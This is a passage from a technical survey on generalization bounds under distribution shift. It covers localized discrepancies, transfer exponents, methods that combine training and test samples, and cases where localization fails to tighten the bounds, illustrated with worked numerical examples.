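disc_r = sup_{h,h′∈H_r} (Q(h ≠ h′) − P(h ≠ h′)).

The definition of this *localized discrepancy* does not use an absolute value, because only disagreements that are more common in testing than in training can make the test error larger than expected. Swapping P and Q can therefore change the discrepancy.

Their Theorem 2 states that for any r > λ, every h in H_r satisfies

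R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + disc_r + λ.

The same proof works because it compares h only with h*, which has training error at most λ and so belongs to H_r. It is enough for r to be at least R_P(h*), but the learner knows neither R_P(h*) nor λ.

### The threshold example in both directions

Suppose first that training inputs come from the narrow interval and test inputs from the wide one. For r below 1/2, H_r contains only thresholds within 2εr of 1/2. Two of these disagree on a short interval inside the narrow one, and this short interval has a smaller probability under Q than under P, so the localized discrepancy is zero. The printed example swaps the words "source" and "target", but the discrepancy is zero in the direction described here.

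Now suppose training inputs come from the wide interval and test inputs from the narrow one. For r ≤ ε, H_r contains the thresholds within r of 1/2. The two outermost thresholds disagree on an interval of length 2r, whose probability is 2r under P and r/ε under Q. The localized discrepancy is the difference, r(1/ε − 2).

The table gives the values for ε = 0.05 and r = 0.01. For a hypothesis with a training error of 0.01, the last two columns compare the bound with the actual test error.

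| Training → test | W | disc_H | disc_r | Localized bound | Actual test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow → wide | infinite | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Wide → narrow | 10 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.1 |

When the training distribution is narrow and the test distribution is wide, the localized bound still works even though the density ratio is infinite. In the reverse direction, the density ratio gives the better bound, because multiplying the training error by W gives exactly 0.1. In general, two hypotheses in H_r disagree with probability at most 2r under P, so disc_r is at most 2(W − 1)r.

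Zhang, Long and colleagues give a similar example in the plane. Training inputs fill a square, test inputs lie on the horizontal line through its centre, and the correct boundary is vertical. For linear classifiers and small r, the localized discrepancy is zero. If the training and test distributions are swapped, it is 1, because two nearly horizontal boundaries that tilt in opposite directions can both classify every point on the line correctly and still disagree on almost the whole square.

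These examples depend on the class being simple. *Connecting sufficient conditions for domain adaptation* (2022) proves that for a rich enough class, the localized discrepancy is zero only if P and Q have the same input distribution. When the input distributions differ, some region is more likely under Q, and a rich class can contain two accurate hypotheses that disagree only on a small part of that region.

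Label noise can also remove the benefit of localization, because H_r limits the total training error rather than the excess risk. Suppose a random 10% of labels are wrong under both distributions, so that λ = 0.2 and r must exceed 0.2. A threshold t then has a training error of 0.1 + 0.8|t − 1/2| on the wide interval, and H_r contains every threshold within 0.125 of 1/2. These include the two thresholds that disagree on the whole narrow interval, so the localized discrepancy is again 0.9.

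*Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) uses a more general definition that can avoid this. It compares the learned classifier ĥ only with hypotheses in a neighbourhood of ĥ, which can be chosen to suit the problem. In the noisy example, a hypothesis with excess risk 0.001 disagrees with the correct rule on 0.00125 of training inputs. If the learner knows that ĥ is this accurate, the neighbourhood can be limited to hypotheses that disagree with ĥ on at most 0.00125 of training inputs. The discrepancy over this neighbourhood is at most (W − 1) × 0.00125, or about 0.011, and it shrinks at the fast rate as ĥ improves.

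### Does localization give a faster rate?

The learner cannot tell exactly which hypotheses belong to H_r, because it sees only their errors on the sample. Zhang, Long and colleagues therefore take the supremum over a slightly larger set, defined by the training error on the sample, that contains H_r with high probability. Let R̂(ĥ) be the error of ĥ on the training sample and D̂ the localized discrepancy estimated over the larger set. For a class of VC dimension d, their Theorem 8 bounds R_Q(ĥ) by

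R̂(ĥ) + D̂ + λ

plus sampling terms of order

√(2r·d log n/n) + √((D̂ + 2r)·d log m/m) + d log n/n + d log m/m,

leaving out the terms for the confidence level. In earlier discrepancy bounds the sampling terms were of order √(d log n/n) + √(d log m/m). Zhang, Long and colleagues describe theirs as the first discrepancy-based bound with a faster rate under the classical assumptions.

For a fixed r, the older and localized training terms both shrink like 1/√n up to logarithms, so localization does not improve the rate in n. It does make the term smaller. With d = 10, n = 100,000 and r = 0.01, the older term is about 0.034 and the localized one is about 0.0048, which is seven times smaller.

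A fast rate requires r to shrink as n grows, and the theorem allows this only if λ is zero or shrinks too. Its condition is r > 𝓔 + λ, where

𝓔 = 4(d(1 + 4 log(n/d)) + log(16/δ))/n

and 1 − δ is the confidence level. If λ = 0, the learner can set r to twice 𝓔, and the training term is then of order d log n/n. If λ is positive, the term is never smaller than √(2λ·d log n/n), which is a slow rate. The small-loss bound for ordinary ERM has the same limitation when the best risk is positive.

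At 95% confidence, 𝓔 is about 0.015 in this example, so the theorem does not apply at r = 0.01, even if λ = 0. Applying it there would require about 161,000 training examples.

The discrepancy can also be much larger than the sampling terms. Thresholds and their opposites have VC dimension 2, for which 𝓔 is about 0.0038 at n = 100,000. At r = 0.01, the larger set used for estimation includes hypotheses with training errors of up to about 0.018. For the shift from the wide interval to the narrow one, this raises the discrepancy from 0.18 to about 0.33. Even at the smallest r that the theorem allows, the discrepancy is about 0.18.

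*On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) applies the same restriction to a family of discrepancies based on f-divergences, which include the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Its general bound contains the square root of the discrepancy, so a discrepancy of order 1/n gives a bound of only order 1/√n. The localized version gives a fast rate under a further condition. It also sets r above the ideal joint error so that the best joint hypothesis stays in the set.

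### When errors shrink in transfer

In some problems the test error is much smaller than the training error. Zhang, Long and colleagues cover these with a *boosted* discrepancy, which raises the disagreement under P to a power γ ≥ 1:

disc_r^γ = sup_{h,h′∈H_r} (Q(h ≠ h′) − P(h ≠ h′)^γ).

Their Theorem 12 states that if λ < r < 1/2, every h in H_r satisfies

R_Q(h) ≤ 2^(γ−1) R_P(h)^γ + disc_r^γ + λ.

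The power γ corresponds to the inverse of the transfer exponent, which relates small excess risks under P and Q.

For example, suppose training inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and test inputs have density 4|x − 1/2|, so few test inputs lie near the correct threshold of 1/2. A threshold off by 0.01 has a training error of 0.01 but a test error of 0.0002. With r = 0.01, the ordinary localized discrepancy is zero and the bound is 0.01. For γ = 2, the boosted discrepancy is 4r²/3, or 0.00013, and the bound is 0.00033.

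Theorem 13 is the finite-sample version. It raises the training-side sampling terms to the power γ, so for γ = 2 the largest of them becomes 2r·d log n/n. With d = 10, n = 100,000 and r = 0.01, this is about 0.00002, and it shrinks like 1/n up to a logarithmic factor even when r is fixed. The test-side terms keep their slower rate, so the benefit is that less training data is needed.

Theorem 13 as printed does not match Theorem 12. Its leading terms are the ordinary training error and the ordinary localized discrepancy, copied from Theorem 8, and it refers to the unboosted training objective. Theorem 12 instead gives the leading terms 2^(γ−1) R̂(ĥ)^γ and the estimated boosted discrepancy. This matters because in the example the unboosted leading terms are about 0.01, far above the test error that boosting is meant to capture.

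### Computing the supremum

Finding the pair of hypotheses whose disagreement changes most can require enormous computation. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that testing the global discrepancy is NP-hard for halfspaces, classifiers with a flat boundary. *Hardness of High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2026) notes that known exact algorithms for halfspace discrepancy take time of order nᵈ, which is about 10⁵⁰ steps for n = 100,000 and d = 10.

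Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Theory and Algorithm for Domain Adaptation*, simplify the problem by fixing one hypothesis of the pair. Their *disparity discrepancy* is

disc_h = sup_{h′∈H} (Q(h ≠ h′) − P(h ≠ h′)),

where h is the classifier whose test error one wants to bound. This is enough because the proof of the classical bound only compares h with h*. In the threshold example with h = h_{1/2}, it reduces the discrepancy from 0.9 to 0.45. Zhang, Liu and colleagues also define a version for classifiers that output scores, and train one network to have a low error while a second searches for the worst h′. Zhang, Long and colleagues later restricted h′ to H_r, which lowers the discrepancy further and removes the requirement that h itself belong to H_r.

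Chandrasekaran and colleagues obtain provably efficient algorithms by allowing the learner to reject the test data. In this setting, called *testable learning with distribution shift*, a learner that accepts the data must output a classifier with a guaranteed test error. It must accept, with high probability, when the training and test inputs have the same distribution. The learner first trains a classifier and then checks its localized discrepancy on unlabelled test inputs.

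One of their tests is for intersections of halfspaces when the training inputs are Gaussian and neither label is too rare. If such a classifier agrees with the correct rule on nearly all training inputs, the two can differ only far from the origin or close to the classifier's own boundary, so the test only has to measure how often test inputs fall in those regions. Its running time is polynomial in the dimension, the number of halfspaces and the inverse of the desired error, although training time can be exponential in the number of halfspaces. The test also accepts many shifted distributions, including heavy-tailed ones, because it does not require the inputs to look Gaussian. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the accept-or-reject approach to regression and gives an efficient algorithm for networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units.

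In *active learning*, the learner chooses a few test inputs to have labelled. In *Discrepancy-Based Active Learning for Domain Adaptation*, de Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues (2021) localize to hypotheses that fit every labelled example to within a tolerance a. If the hypotheses and loss are all Lipschitz with constant 1, two such hypotheses can differ at a test input by at most 2a plus twice the distance to the nearest labelled input. Averaging this bound over test inputs bounds the localized discrepancy without computing a supremum. The algorithm therefore chooses which inputs to label to minimize the average distance, and it scales to around 100,000 images.

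Restricting the comparison to accurate hypotheses requires a stronger assumption than a small λ. Some hypothesis must be accurate at every training and test input in the sample, so a single input with conflicting labels can invalidate the guarantee. *Regularized Transport Weights* (2026) also chooses and weights the points to label by minimizing a discrepancy. This discrepancy measures how much the difference in risk between two hypotheses changes from one distribution to the other, so any change that affects both risks equally cancels.

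### The error that no unlabelled data can reveal

In the earlier example with cats and dogs, λ can be zero if the labels stay the same but is 1 if they all flip, and the learner cannot tell which has happened from unlabelled images. Every discrepancy-based bound in the survey by Redko and colleagues contains a term of this kind that the learner cannot estimate.

Localization makes the problem worse in one respect, because the learner must also choose r without knowing λ. If r is too small, H_r may exclude h*. The bound then holds only if λ is replaced by the smallest joint error within H_r, which may be much larger than λ. Zhang, Long and colleagues say that a larger r is safer but may increase the discrepancy.

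Methods that make the two distributions look alike can increase λ without any visible sign. Mansour and colleagues reweight the training examples to minimize the discrepancy, but Stavropoulos (2026) points out in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* that this can increase λ arbitrarily. Another approach learns a representation in which a classifier cannot tell training inputs from test inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, states that matching inputs cannot create labels where the training data have no information.

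Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, replace λ with a different assumption. Suppose one labelling rule f is correct under both distributions. The test error of ĥ then exceeds its training error by Q(ĥ ≠ f) − P(ĥ ≠ f). They assume that this gap is no larger than the largest gap obtained by replacing f with a hypothesis in the class, which bounds the test error by R_P(ĥ) + disc_ĥ. They justify this by arguing that f is not chosen to make ĥ fail. The assumption is plausible for a class that can represent many rules, but unlabelled data cannot confirm it.

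*ODD* (2025) extends this bound to cases where the labelling rule differs between training and testing. Its bound has an explicit λ term, which is zero when the two rules agree.

The bound also depends on finding the worst hypothesis. Because the error rate is hard to optimize directly, practitioners maximize a smoother substitute. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) shows that a poorly chosen substitute can underestimate the discrepancy, so the bound looks tighter but may lie below the true test error.

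Stavropoulos keeps λ but removes the training error from the bound. The *shift multiaccuracy error* of h is

S(h) = sup_{f∈H} (Q(h ≠ f) − R_P(f)).

It involves training labels and test inputs, but no test labels. Taking f = h* gives Q(h ≠ h*) ≤ R_P(h*) + S(h), and adding R_Q(h*) gives

R_Q(h) ≤ λ + S(h).

Existing algorithms can find a predictor for which S(h) is at most disc_h plus a small error. The resulting bound is λ + disc_h, whereas ordinary training gives λ + disc_h plus the best training error in the class.

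A smaller bound does not always mean a better predictor. With no shift and 10% label noise, the bound improves from 0.3 to 0.2. One predictor with S(h) = 0 applies the correct rule but flips its answer at random 10% of the time. It disagrees with every f exactly as often as the noisy labels do, but its error rate is 0.18, compared with 0.1 for the correct rule.

Localization removes this anomaly. The proof uses only f = h*, so the supremum in S(h) can be restricted to H_r for any r > λ. In the noisy example, a hypothesis that disagrees with the correct rule on a fraction a of inputs has error 0.1 + 0.8a. If r is just above 0.2, then a is at most about 0.125, and the localized value of S for the correct rule is at most 0.2 × 0.125 − 0.1 = −0.075. The bound on the correct rule's error falls from 0.3 to 0.125, close to the true value of 0.1.

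Stavropoulos also uses the unlocalized S(h) as the guarantee for learners that may reject the test data. If the global Rademacher complexity under the training distribution is at most ε for samples of size k, such a learner can guarantee S(h) of order ε when the number of examples is about k times a power of 1/ε. If the complexity at size k is a large enough multiple of ε, the learner needs at least about √k examples. This lower bound assumes that k is at least of order 1/ε² and that the class contains the constant 1 and the opposite of every hypothesis. It holds even when a hypothesis in the class fits the training labels perfectly.

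## Adding a few labelled examples from the test distribution

A few labelled test examples can provide information that unlabelled inputs don't. In the example with cats and dogs, a single labelled test image shows whether the labels have flipped. Such labels are often expensive, so suppose the learner has n_P labelled examples from P and a much smaller number, n_Q, from Q. A localized argument shows how the learner can do about as well as if it had trained on the better of the two samples alone, without knowing which is better.

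### The transfer exponent

Let e_P(h) and e_Q(h) be the excess risks of h under P and Q. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, call ρ > 0 a *transfer exponent* if there is a constant C such that every h in H satisfies

e_Q(h)^ρ ≤ C·e_P(h).

The test excess risk is then at most (C·e_P(h))^(1/ρ). When ρ = 1, it is at most a constant times the training excess risk, as it is when the density ratio is bounded and the class is well specified. A larger ρ means slower transfer. A finite ρ requires h_P to be best under Q, because e_P(h_P) = 0 implies e_Q(h_P) = 0.

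For example, let the hypotheses be thresholds on the line, with the correct threshold at 0 and no label noise. Test inputs are uniform on [−1, 1], and training inputs have density |x| on the same interval. A threshold at t misclassifies a fraction t²/2 of training inputs and |t|/2 of test inputs. The square of the test error is therefore half the training error, so ρ = 2 and C = 1/2. The density ratio is 1/(2|x|), which is unbounded near 0, and even E_P[w²] is infinite.

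The exponent reflects how rare training inputs are near the correct threshold. About one in 100,000 training inputs lies within 0.003 of 0, while about one in 1,000 test inputs lies within 0.001. The smaller sample therefore locates the threshold more precisely, and about 316 test examples (the square root of 100,000) would locate it as precisely as the whole training sample. If P and Q trade places, the exponent becomes 1/2. The boosted localized discrepancy was designed for situations where the exponent is below 1.

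The exponent ρ can also be small when a discrepancy is large. Suppose training inputs are uniform on [0, 2], test inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and the correct threshold is 1/2. The test error is at most twice the training error, so ρ = 1 and the test error falls at the fast rate. But disc_H is 1/2, so a bound that adds the discrepancy never falls below 1/2. In the earlier example with two spheres of different sizes, the density ratio is infinite, but ρ = 1 and C = 1 because a wrong plane through the origin misclassifies the same fraction of each sphere.

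### Filtering hypotheses with the test sample

The procedure of Hanneke and Kpotufe is for classification with a class of VC dimension d. It starts with ERM on the test sample, which gives a classifier ĥ_Q. Let D(h) be the fraction of the n_Q labelled test examples on which h and ĥ_Q disagree. The procedure keeps every h whose error on the test sample exceeds that of ĥ_Q by at most

c√(D(h)·A) + cA, where A = (d log(n_Q/d) + log(1/δ))/n_Q

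and c is a numerical constant. From the hypotheses that remain, it selects the one with the smallest error on the training sample.

The confidence radius is localized because it depends on D(h), which bounds the variance of the difference in error between h and ĥ_Q. If d = 10 and n_Q = 1,000, then up to constants and logarithms, a global radius would be √(10/1,000) = 0.1 for every hypothesis, while the localized radius is 0.02 for a classifier that disagrees with ĥ_Q on 1% of the test examples.

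The analysis assumes a noise condition under each distribution, with noise exponents β_P and β_Q. The condition is the power version of the variance condition, with the probability of disagreement in place of the variance.

Every hypothesis that passes the filter has a low test excess risk. Its true error exceeds that of ĥ_Q by at most a multiple of the radius, and the noise condition bounds the disagreement term in the radius by a power of the excess risk. Solving the resulting inequality, as in the derivation of the rate n^(−1/(2−β)), gives a test excess risk of order (d/n_Q)^(1/(2−β_Q)), up to logarithms, which is also the rate of ERM on the test sample. This guarantee holds however misleading the training data are. With the global radius, the filter would also admit hypotheses with a test excess risk of about 0.1, and the guarantee would lose its fast rate in n_Q.

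The second guarantee comes from the training sample. If h_P is also best under Q, its true error under Q is no larger than that of ĥ_Q, so its error on the test sample can be larger only by chance. The radius is large enough to cover this difference with high probability, so h_P passes the filter. The last step runs ERM on the training sample over a smaller class that still contains h_P. The localized bound for this class gives a training excess risk of order (d/n_P)^(1/(2−β_P)), which the transfer exponent converts into a bound on the test excess risk.

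### Upper and lower bounds

Both guarantees hold for the same classifier, so with high probability its test excess risk is at most a constant times

min{(d/n_P)^(1/((2−β_P)ρ)), (d/n_Q)^(1/(2−β_Q))},

up to logarithmic factors. The table gives both terms for d = 10, n_P = 100,000 and n_Q = 1,000, with the same noise exponent β for both distributions and constants ignored. The bound is the smaller of the test term and the training term for the relevant ρ.

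| β | Test term | Training term, ρ = 1 | Training term, ρ = 2 | Training term, ρ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.046 |
| 1/2 | 0.046 | 0.0022 | 0.046 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.22 |

With equal noise exponents, the training sample is worth about d(n_P/d)^(1/ρ) test examples. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) gives the same interpretation of ρ but leaves out d. Here the training sample is worth 100,000 test examples for ρ = 1, 1,000 for ρ = 2 and about 215 for ρ = 3. For ρ = 3, extra training data do not lower the bound until there are more than ten million training examples.

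Differences in noise also matter. If ρ = 1, β_P = 1 and β_Q = 0, the training term is still 0.0001, but the test sample would need a billion examples to match it. Clean laboratory data can therefore be more useful than data from the noisy setting where the classifier will be used.

As long as ρ is finite, the training term keeps falling as n_P grows. But if h_P is not best under Q, more training data eventually stop helping. Hanneke and Kpotufe analyse a related rule for this case, which uses the ERM classifier from the training sample if it passes the filter and ĥ_Q otherwise. Its training term is e_Q(h_P) plus a term of the earlier form, with an exponent defined by comparing test errors to that of h_P. Suppose e_Q(h_P) = 0.004, this exponent is 1 and β = 1. With 100,000 training examples, the training term is 0.0041, and unlimited training data would lower it only to 0.004. The test term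 is smaller than the training term once there are more than about 2,500 test labels.

The lower bound has the same form as the upper bound, without the logarithms. It holds for ρ ≥ 1, noise exponents below 1 and classes of VC dimension at least 9. For any learning method, there is a pair of distributions with these exponents for which the test excess risk exceeds a constant times the minimum above, with probability at least 2%. So in the worst case, a method that uses both samples cannot do much better than one that uses only the more informative sample.

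### What the learner has to know

The learner needs the class, its VC dimension, the confidence level and the constant c, but not ρ, the noise exponents, the density ratio or knowledge of which sample is better. Hanneke and Kpotufe describe their procedures as theoretical, and minimizing the number of errors under such a constraint is hard for many classes.

Ordinary validation, which trains one classifier on each sample and compares them on held-out test data, does not adapt in this way. Suppose that, in the earlier example with two constant predictors, the wrong one has an excess risk of 0.05 under both distributions. Unlimited training data identify the right one. But if the learner has 100 test labels for training and another 100 for validation, the wrong label has the majority in both about one time in ten, and validation then selects the wrong predictor. The filter would usually keep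 both predictors, and the training data would then identify the right one.

The learner can also swap the roles of the two samples, filtering hypotheses with the training data and then minimizing the error on the test sample. This is convenient when the training data arrive first, because the learner can discard them after filtering. However, it requires h_P to be best under Q, since otherwise the filter may remove every hypothesis that performs well under Q.

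Localized confidence sets can also help decide which labels to buy. With no label noise, ρ = 2 and d = 10, reaching an excess risk of 0.01 takes about 1,000 test labels or 100,000 training labels, so training labels are the better purchase only if each costs less than a hundredth as much as a test label. Hanneke and Kpotufe give a procedure that spends roughly the same amount on each kind, doubling that amount repeatedly until either sample is sufficient. To check the training sample, the procedure uses unlabelled test inputs to measure the largest disagreement between the sample's ERM classifier and any classifier that the sample cannot distinguish from it. If h_P is best under Q, the total cost is within logarithmic factors of the cheaper option's worst-case cost, and the procedure needs no estimate of the transfer exponent.

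### When the two samples complement each other

The transfer exponent describes the worst hypothesis with a given training excess risk, and a few test labels may rule out that hypothesis. *Help Me Help You* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2024) gives an example with two features. The label is the first feature plus noise of variance 1, and each predictor is a multiple of one feature. The two features are always equal in training, so they predict the label equally well, but they are independent in testing, where the second feature is useless.

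Training data alone cannot rule out the predictor equal to the second feature, which has a test excess risk of 2. Every multiple of the second feature has a test excess risk of at least 1, so 100 test examples are usually enough to reject them all. The 100,000 training examples then determine the multiple of the first feature, with an excess risk of about 0.00001, compared with about 0.01 using only the test examples.

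To describe such cases, Hanneke and Kpotufe define two functions. The *weak modulus* δ(ε) is the largest test excess risk of any hypothesis with training excess risk at most ε. The *strong modulus* is, in simplified form,

δ(ε₁, ε₂) = sup{e_Q(h) : e_Q(h) ≤ ε₁ and e_P(h) ≤ ε₂}.

It is never larger than min{ε₁, δ(ε₂)}, which is what the better sample gives on its own. Transfer exponents, density-ratio bounds and discrepancies limit only the weak modulus, so they don't capture the gain in the two-feature example.

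Their general procedure builds a *strong confidence set* for each distribution. For a radius ε and some constant K > 1, such a set contains every hypothesis with excess risk at most ε/K and none with excess risk above ε. If the two sets overlap, the learner can return any hypothesis in both. Otherwise it minimizes the training risk over a smaller confidence set for the test distribution. With radii ε_Q and ε_P, the returned hypothesis has test excess risk at most about the modulus δ(ε_Q, ε_P), which the learner does not need to know. A lower bound for classification shows that this bound cannot be improved in general, even for pairs of distributions where the samples complement each other.

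The confidence sets determine whether this bound is localized. For classification, the simplest sets come from global uniform convergence and have a radius of order √(d/n). Sets that reach the fast rate use localized fixed points computed from the sample. For linear regression, suitable sets have a radius of order d/n.

If both the loss and the class are convex, the strong modulus equals min{ε₁, δ(ε₂)}. This holds because a hypothesis with low training risk but high test risk can be mixed with one for which both are low. Every mixture has low training risk, and some mixture has a test excess risk of exactly ε₁, so the test sample cannot rule that mixture out. In the running example, multiplying by W gives 0.001 for the training sample, and 1,000 test examples give 0.01. Improving the bound would take more than 10,000 test examples.

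This result covers only bounds that measure total excess risk, which can hide a gain from pooling of up to about a factor of d. Suppose d = 10 and both samples have the same true linear function and noise variance 1. Every direction has mean square 1 in both distributions, except that the tenth has mean square 0.001 in training. Least squares has a test excess risk of about 0.01 with either the 100,000 training examples or the 1,000 test examples alone. Pooling the samples reduces it to about 0.001, because the training data accurately determine the coefficients in nine directions and the test data provide most of the information about the tenth.

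Pooling is safe here only because training and testing share the same labelling rule. If there is a single input, always labelled 0 in training and 1 in testing, a predictor trained on the pooled data outputs 0 whenever n_P > n_Q, although one test label would be enough to learn the right answer. This is *negative transfer*, where adding data from the training distribution makes the predictor worse.

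### A stochastic gradient version

*Mixed-Sample SGD* (Deng and Kpotufe, 2025) replaces the search over a filtered class with stochastic gradient descent for convex losses, updating a model using one example at a time. The aim is still to minimize the training risk while keeping the risk on the test sample within a fixed margin of its minimum.

At each step, the method draws a training example with probability 1/(1 + λ) and a test example otherwise. In parallel, it trains a reference model on test examples alone. If the first model's loss on a test example exceeds the reference model's by more than the margin, λ increases and test examples become more frequent. Otherwise, λ decreases. The method therefore doesn't need cross-validation to choose a fixed mixture.

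For linear regression with bounded inputs, the test excess risk is at most a constant times

min{σ²d/n_Q, Λσ²d/n_P + e_Q(h_P)},

where Λ is the largest ratio of test to training mean squares in any direction, and the confidence terms are left out. The margin is of order d/n_Q, so this is a localized guarantee with a fast rate in both sample sizes. For general convex losses, they use global Rademacher complexity, and both sampling terms are of order 1/√n.

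The number of steps in the theorem grows like the square of n_P·n_Q/d². For d = 10, n_P = 100,000 and n_Q = 1,000, that is a trillion steps, ignoring constants. The experiments suggest far fewer are enough. On exam scores from 139 schools, with 100 test examples and 100 to 500 training examples, the method had lower error than ERM on either sample. It also beat *hypothesis transfer*, which fits the test sample while penalizing distance from the training solution. A standard constrained method was about as accurate but much slower. On images of cats and dogs with an unhelpful training sample, hypothesis transfer was slightly more accurate, but its running time rose steeply with the number of test examples.

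### Limiting one kind of error

*Neyman–Pearson classification* limits one kind of error while minimizing the other. For example, a heavy-rain detector might have to keep its false-alarm rate below 10% while missing as few storms as possible. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift* (Kalan, Neugut and colleagues, 2025) allows the distributions of both classes to change, so a classifier with a 10% false-alarm rate in training may have a higher one in testing.

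The procedure first keeps classifiers that approximately meet the false-alarm limit on the test sample and miss few positives there. It then applies the original limit to the training sample, loosening it only as far as needed for at least one of these classifiers to meet it, and removes those that do not. Among the rest, it looks for a classifier whose miss rate is close to the lowest on both samples. If there is none, it minimizes the miss rate on the test sample.

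For convex classes and losses, the excess miss rate is at most a constant times the smaller of two terms. The first is of order 1/√n, where n is the number of test positives. The second is a modulus applied to the training error, plus any persistent bias. The false-alarm rate has a similar two-term bound. Both bounds have slow rates and use global, not localized, Rademacher complexity.

Kalan and colleagues tested the procedure on two climate datasets, with training and test data from different locations. They used 40 labelled test examples per class and 50 to 950 training examples per class. When the training location was informative, the procedure kept false alarms closer to the 10% limit and missed fewer heavy-rain events than training on the labelled test examples alone. When the training location was uninformative, the procedure did about as well as training on those examples alone.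 The theorem does not cover these experiments because they used neural networks, which do not form a convex class, and because at a 10% limit and 95% confidence it requires more than 21,000 negative test examples.

### Choosing among causal predictors

Knowledge of cause and effect can narrow the choice to a few predictors. In two patient populations, a disease may depend on its causes in the same way but have a different link to a symptom. A predictor that uses only the causes is safe to transfer, but one that also uses the symptom is more accurate if the link to the symptom is the same in both populations.

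In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) study this choice for linear regression. They fit one predictor to the training data for each of M candidate sets of features and use the labelled test sample to choose among them. They use half of that sample to discard candidates whose squared distance from the test sample's own least-squares predictor exceeds a threshold of order d/n_Q. If none remains, the procedure returns the least-squares predictor, which prevents negative transfer.

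The procedure uses the other half to combine the remaining candidates into an *aggregate*, a weighted average whose risk is within order (log M)/n_Q of the best candidate's. It discards candidates whose squared distance from the aggregate exceeds this order, forms a new aggregate and repeats until nothing changes. The confidence sets are localized in that they shrink around the current aggregate, but their size depends on the number of candidates, not on a local Rademacher complexity.

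The method can identify the best candidate if every other candidate's test risk is higher by at least order (log M)/n_Q. With all 1,024 subsets of ten features as candidates and n_Q = 1,000, this margin is about 0.007. Choosing the candidate with the lowest error on the test sample may require a margin of order √((log M)/n_Q), which is about 0.08 here. The guarantee assumes bounded data, enough training examples, and inputs that vary in every direction under both distributions.

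When the margins are large enough and one candidate is the best linear predictor under Q, reaching an excess risk of ε takes on the order of d test labels instead of d/ε. For d = 10 and ε = 0.001, that is 10 labels instead of 10,000, up to constant factors. Kostin and colleagues show that in linear causal models, large changes in the causal mechanisms produce large margins, so causal knowledge helps most when the shift is large. They also prove that the margin condition is necessary up to constants. Even with two candidates and unlimited training data, no algorithm can reliably match the better one when their test risks differ by much less than 1/n_Q.

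## Cases where localization does not improve the bound

Localization loses its advantage when the variance condition fails. Transferring the bound from the training to the test distribution can also lose the fast rate when the class is misspecified or the density ratio is infinite. Even without these problems, localization may not help, for example when the class is very rich or the sample is too small for the faster rate to outweigh the theorem's constants.

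### Very rich classes

The *metric entropy* of a class is the logarithm of its covering number at scale ε. Suppose it is of order ε^(−p), so a larger p means a richer class. For Lipschitz functions, p is the number of input variables.

To bound the complexity, Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, use a form of Dudley's entropy integral that stops at a smallest scale δ, which one can choose freely. For a ball of squared radius r, the bound is of order

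δ + (1/√n) ∫ ε^(−p/2) dε, with the integral running from δ to √r.

For p < 2, the coarse scales near √r contribute most. Taking δ = 0 gives a bound of order r^((2−p)/4)/√n, which shrinks with the ball and has fixed point n^(−2/(2+p)). For p > 2, the finest scales contribute most, and the best choice is δ = n^(−1/p). The bound is then of order n^(−1/p) for both the small ball and the whole class. A small ball contains almost as many fine variations as the whole class, so shrinking it reduces the complexity little. At p = 2, both rates are 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors.

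The table compares p = 1 with p = 3 for n = 100,000, ignoring constants. Weighting replaces n with n/W in these rates if the covering numbers are defined using the largest difference between two functions over all inputs as the distance.

| Bound | p = 1 | p = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Global | 0.0032 | 0.022 |
| Localized | 0.00046 | 0.022 |
| Global, weighted, W = 10 | 0.01 | 0.046 |
| Localized, weighted, W = 10 | 0.0022 | 0.046 |

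Other estimators can do better than this bound. In well-specified regression with squared loss, the best possible rate is typically n^(−2/(2+p)) for every p, which is 0.01 for p = 3 and n = 100,000. For some classes with p > 2, ERM converges more slowly than the best estimator, so a sharper proof could not show that ERM achieves this rate.

### Large constants

The constant of 704 in the localized theorem can hide the faster rate at realistic sample sizes. Consider linear regression with squared loss and with labels and predictions between 0 and 1, so that L = 2 and B₀ = 1. With K close to 1 and the deviation terms left out, the localized bound is

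704·B₀L²·d/n = 2,816 d/n,

and the global bound is 2L√(d/n) = 4√(d/n). They cross at n = 704²·d, or about 500,000 examples per feature. With ten features, that is five million examples. At n = 100,000, the localized bound is 0.28 and the global bound is 0.04.

If the constant were 6, the bounds would cross at 36 examples per feature, or 360 in total. But that constant requires bounding the star-hull of the excess losses, which the calculation for linear predictors does not do. When labels and predictions range from −1 to 1, as in the running example, L is 4 and both thresholds are four times as high.

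Weighting multiplies the localized bound by W and the global bound by √W, so it multiplies both sample-size thresholds by W. For W = 10 and ten features, the thresholds become 50 million and 3,600 examples. For unweighted ERM in a well-specified class, both bounds grow by a factor of W, so the thresholds do not change.

The large constant comes from the proof. Bounding the sum over shells by 2ψ(r)/B instead of 5ψ(r)/B would reduce the constant's largest part from 484 to about 77. Even then, the guarantee would be much larger than the actual error. Labels between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 1/4, so if the true function is linear, ordinary least squares has an average excess risk of at most about 0.000025 at n = 100,000. The localized guarantee is about 11,000 times this value. ERM can learn at the fast rate long before the sample size reaches the crossing point, where the guarantee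 improves.

### Algorithms that fit their training data exactly

Neural networks often have more parameters than training examples and fit every training label. Localization would help if the networks that training produces formed a simple part of the class. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, show that restricting the class to these networks may not help. They take the supremum over only the hypotheses that the algorithm outputs, after excluding a low-probability set of training samples. In their examples, all of these hypotheses have a tiny test error, yet the uniform bound is close to 1.

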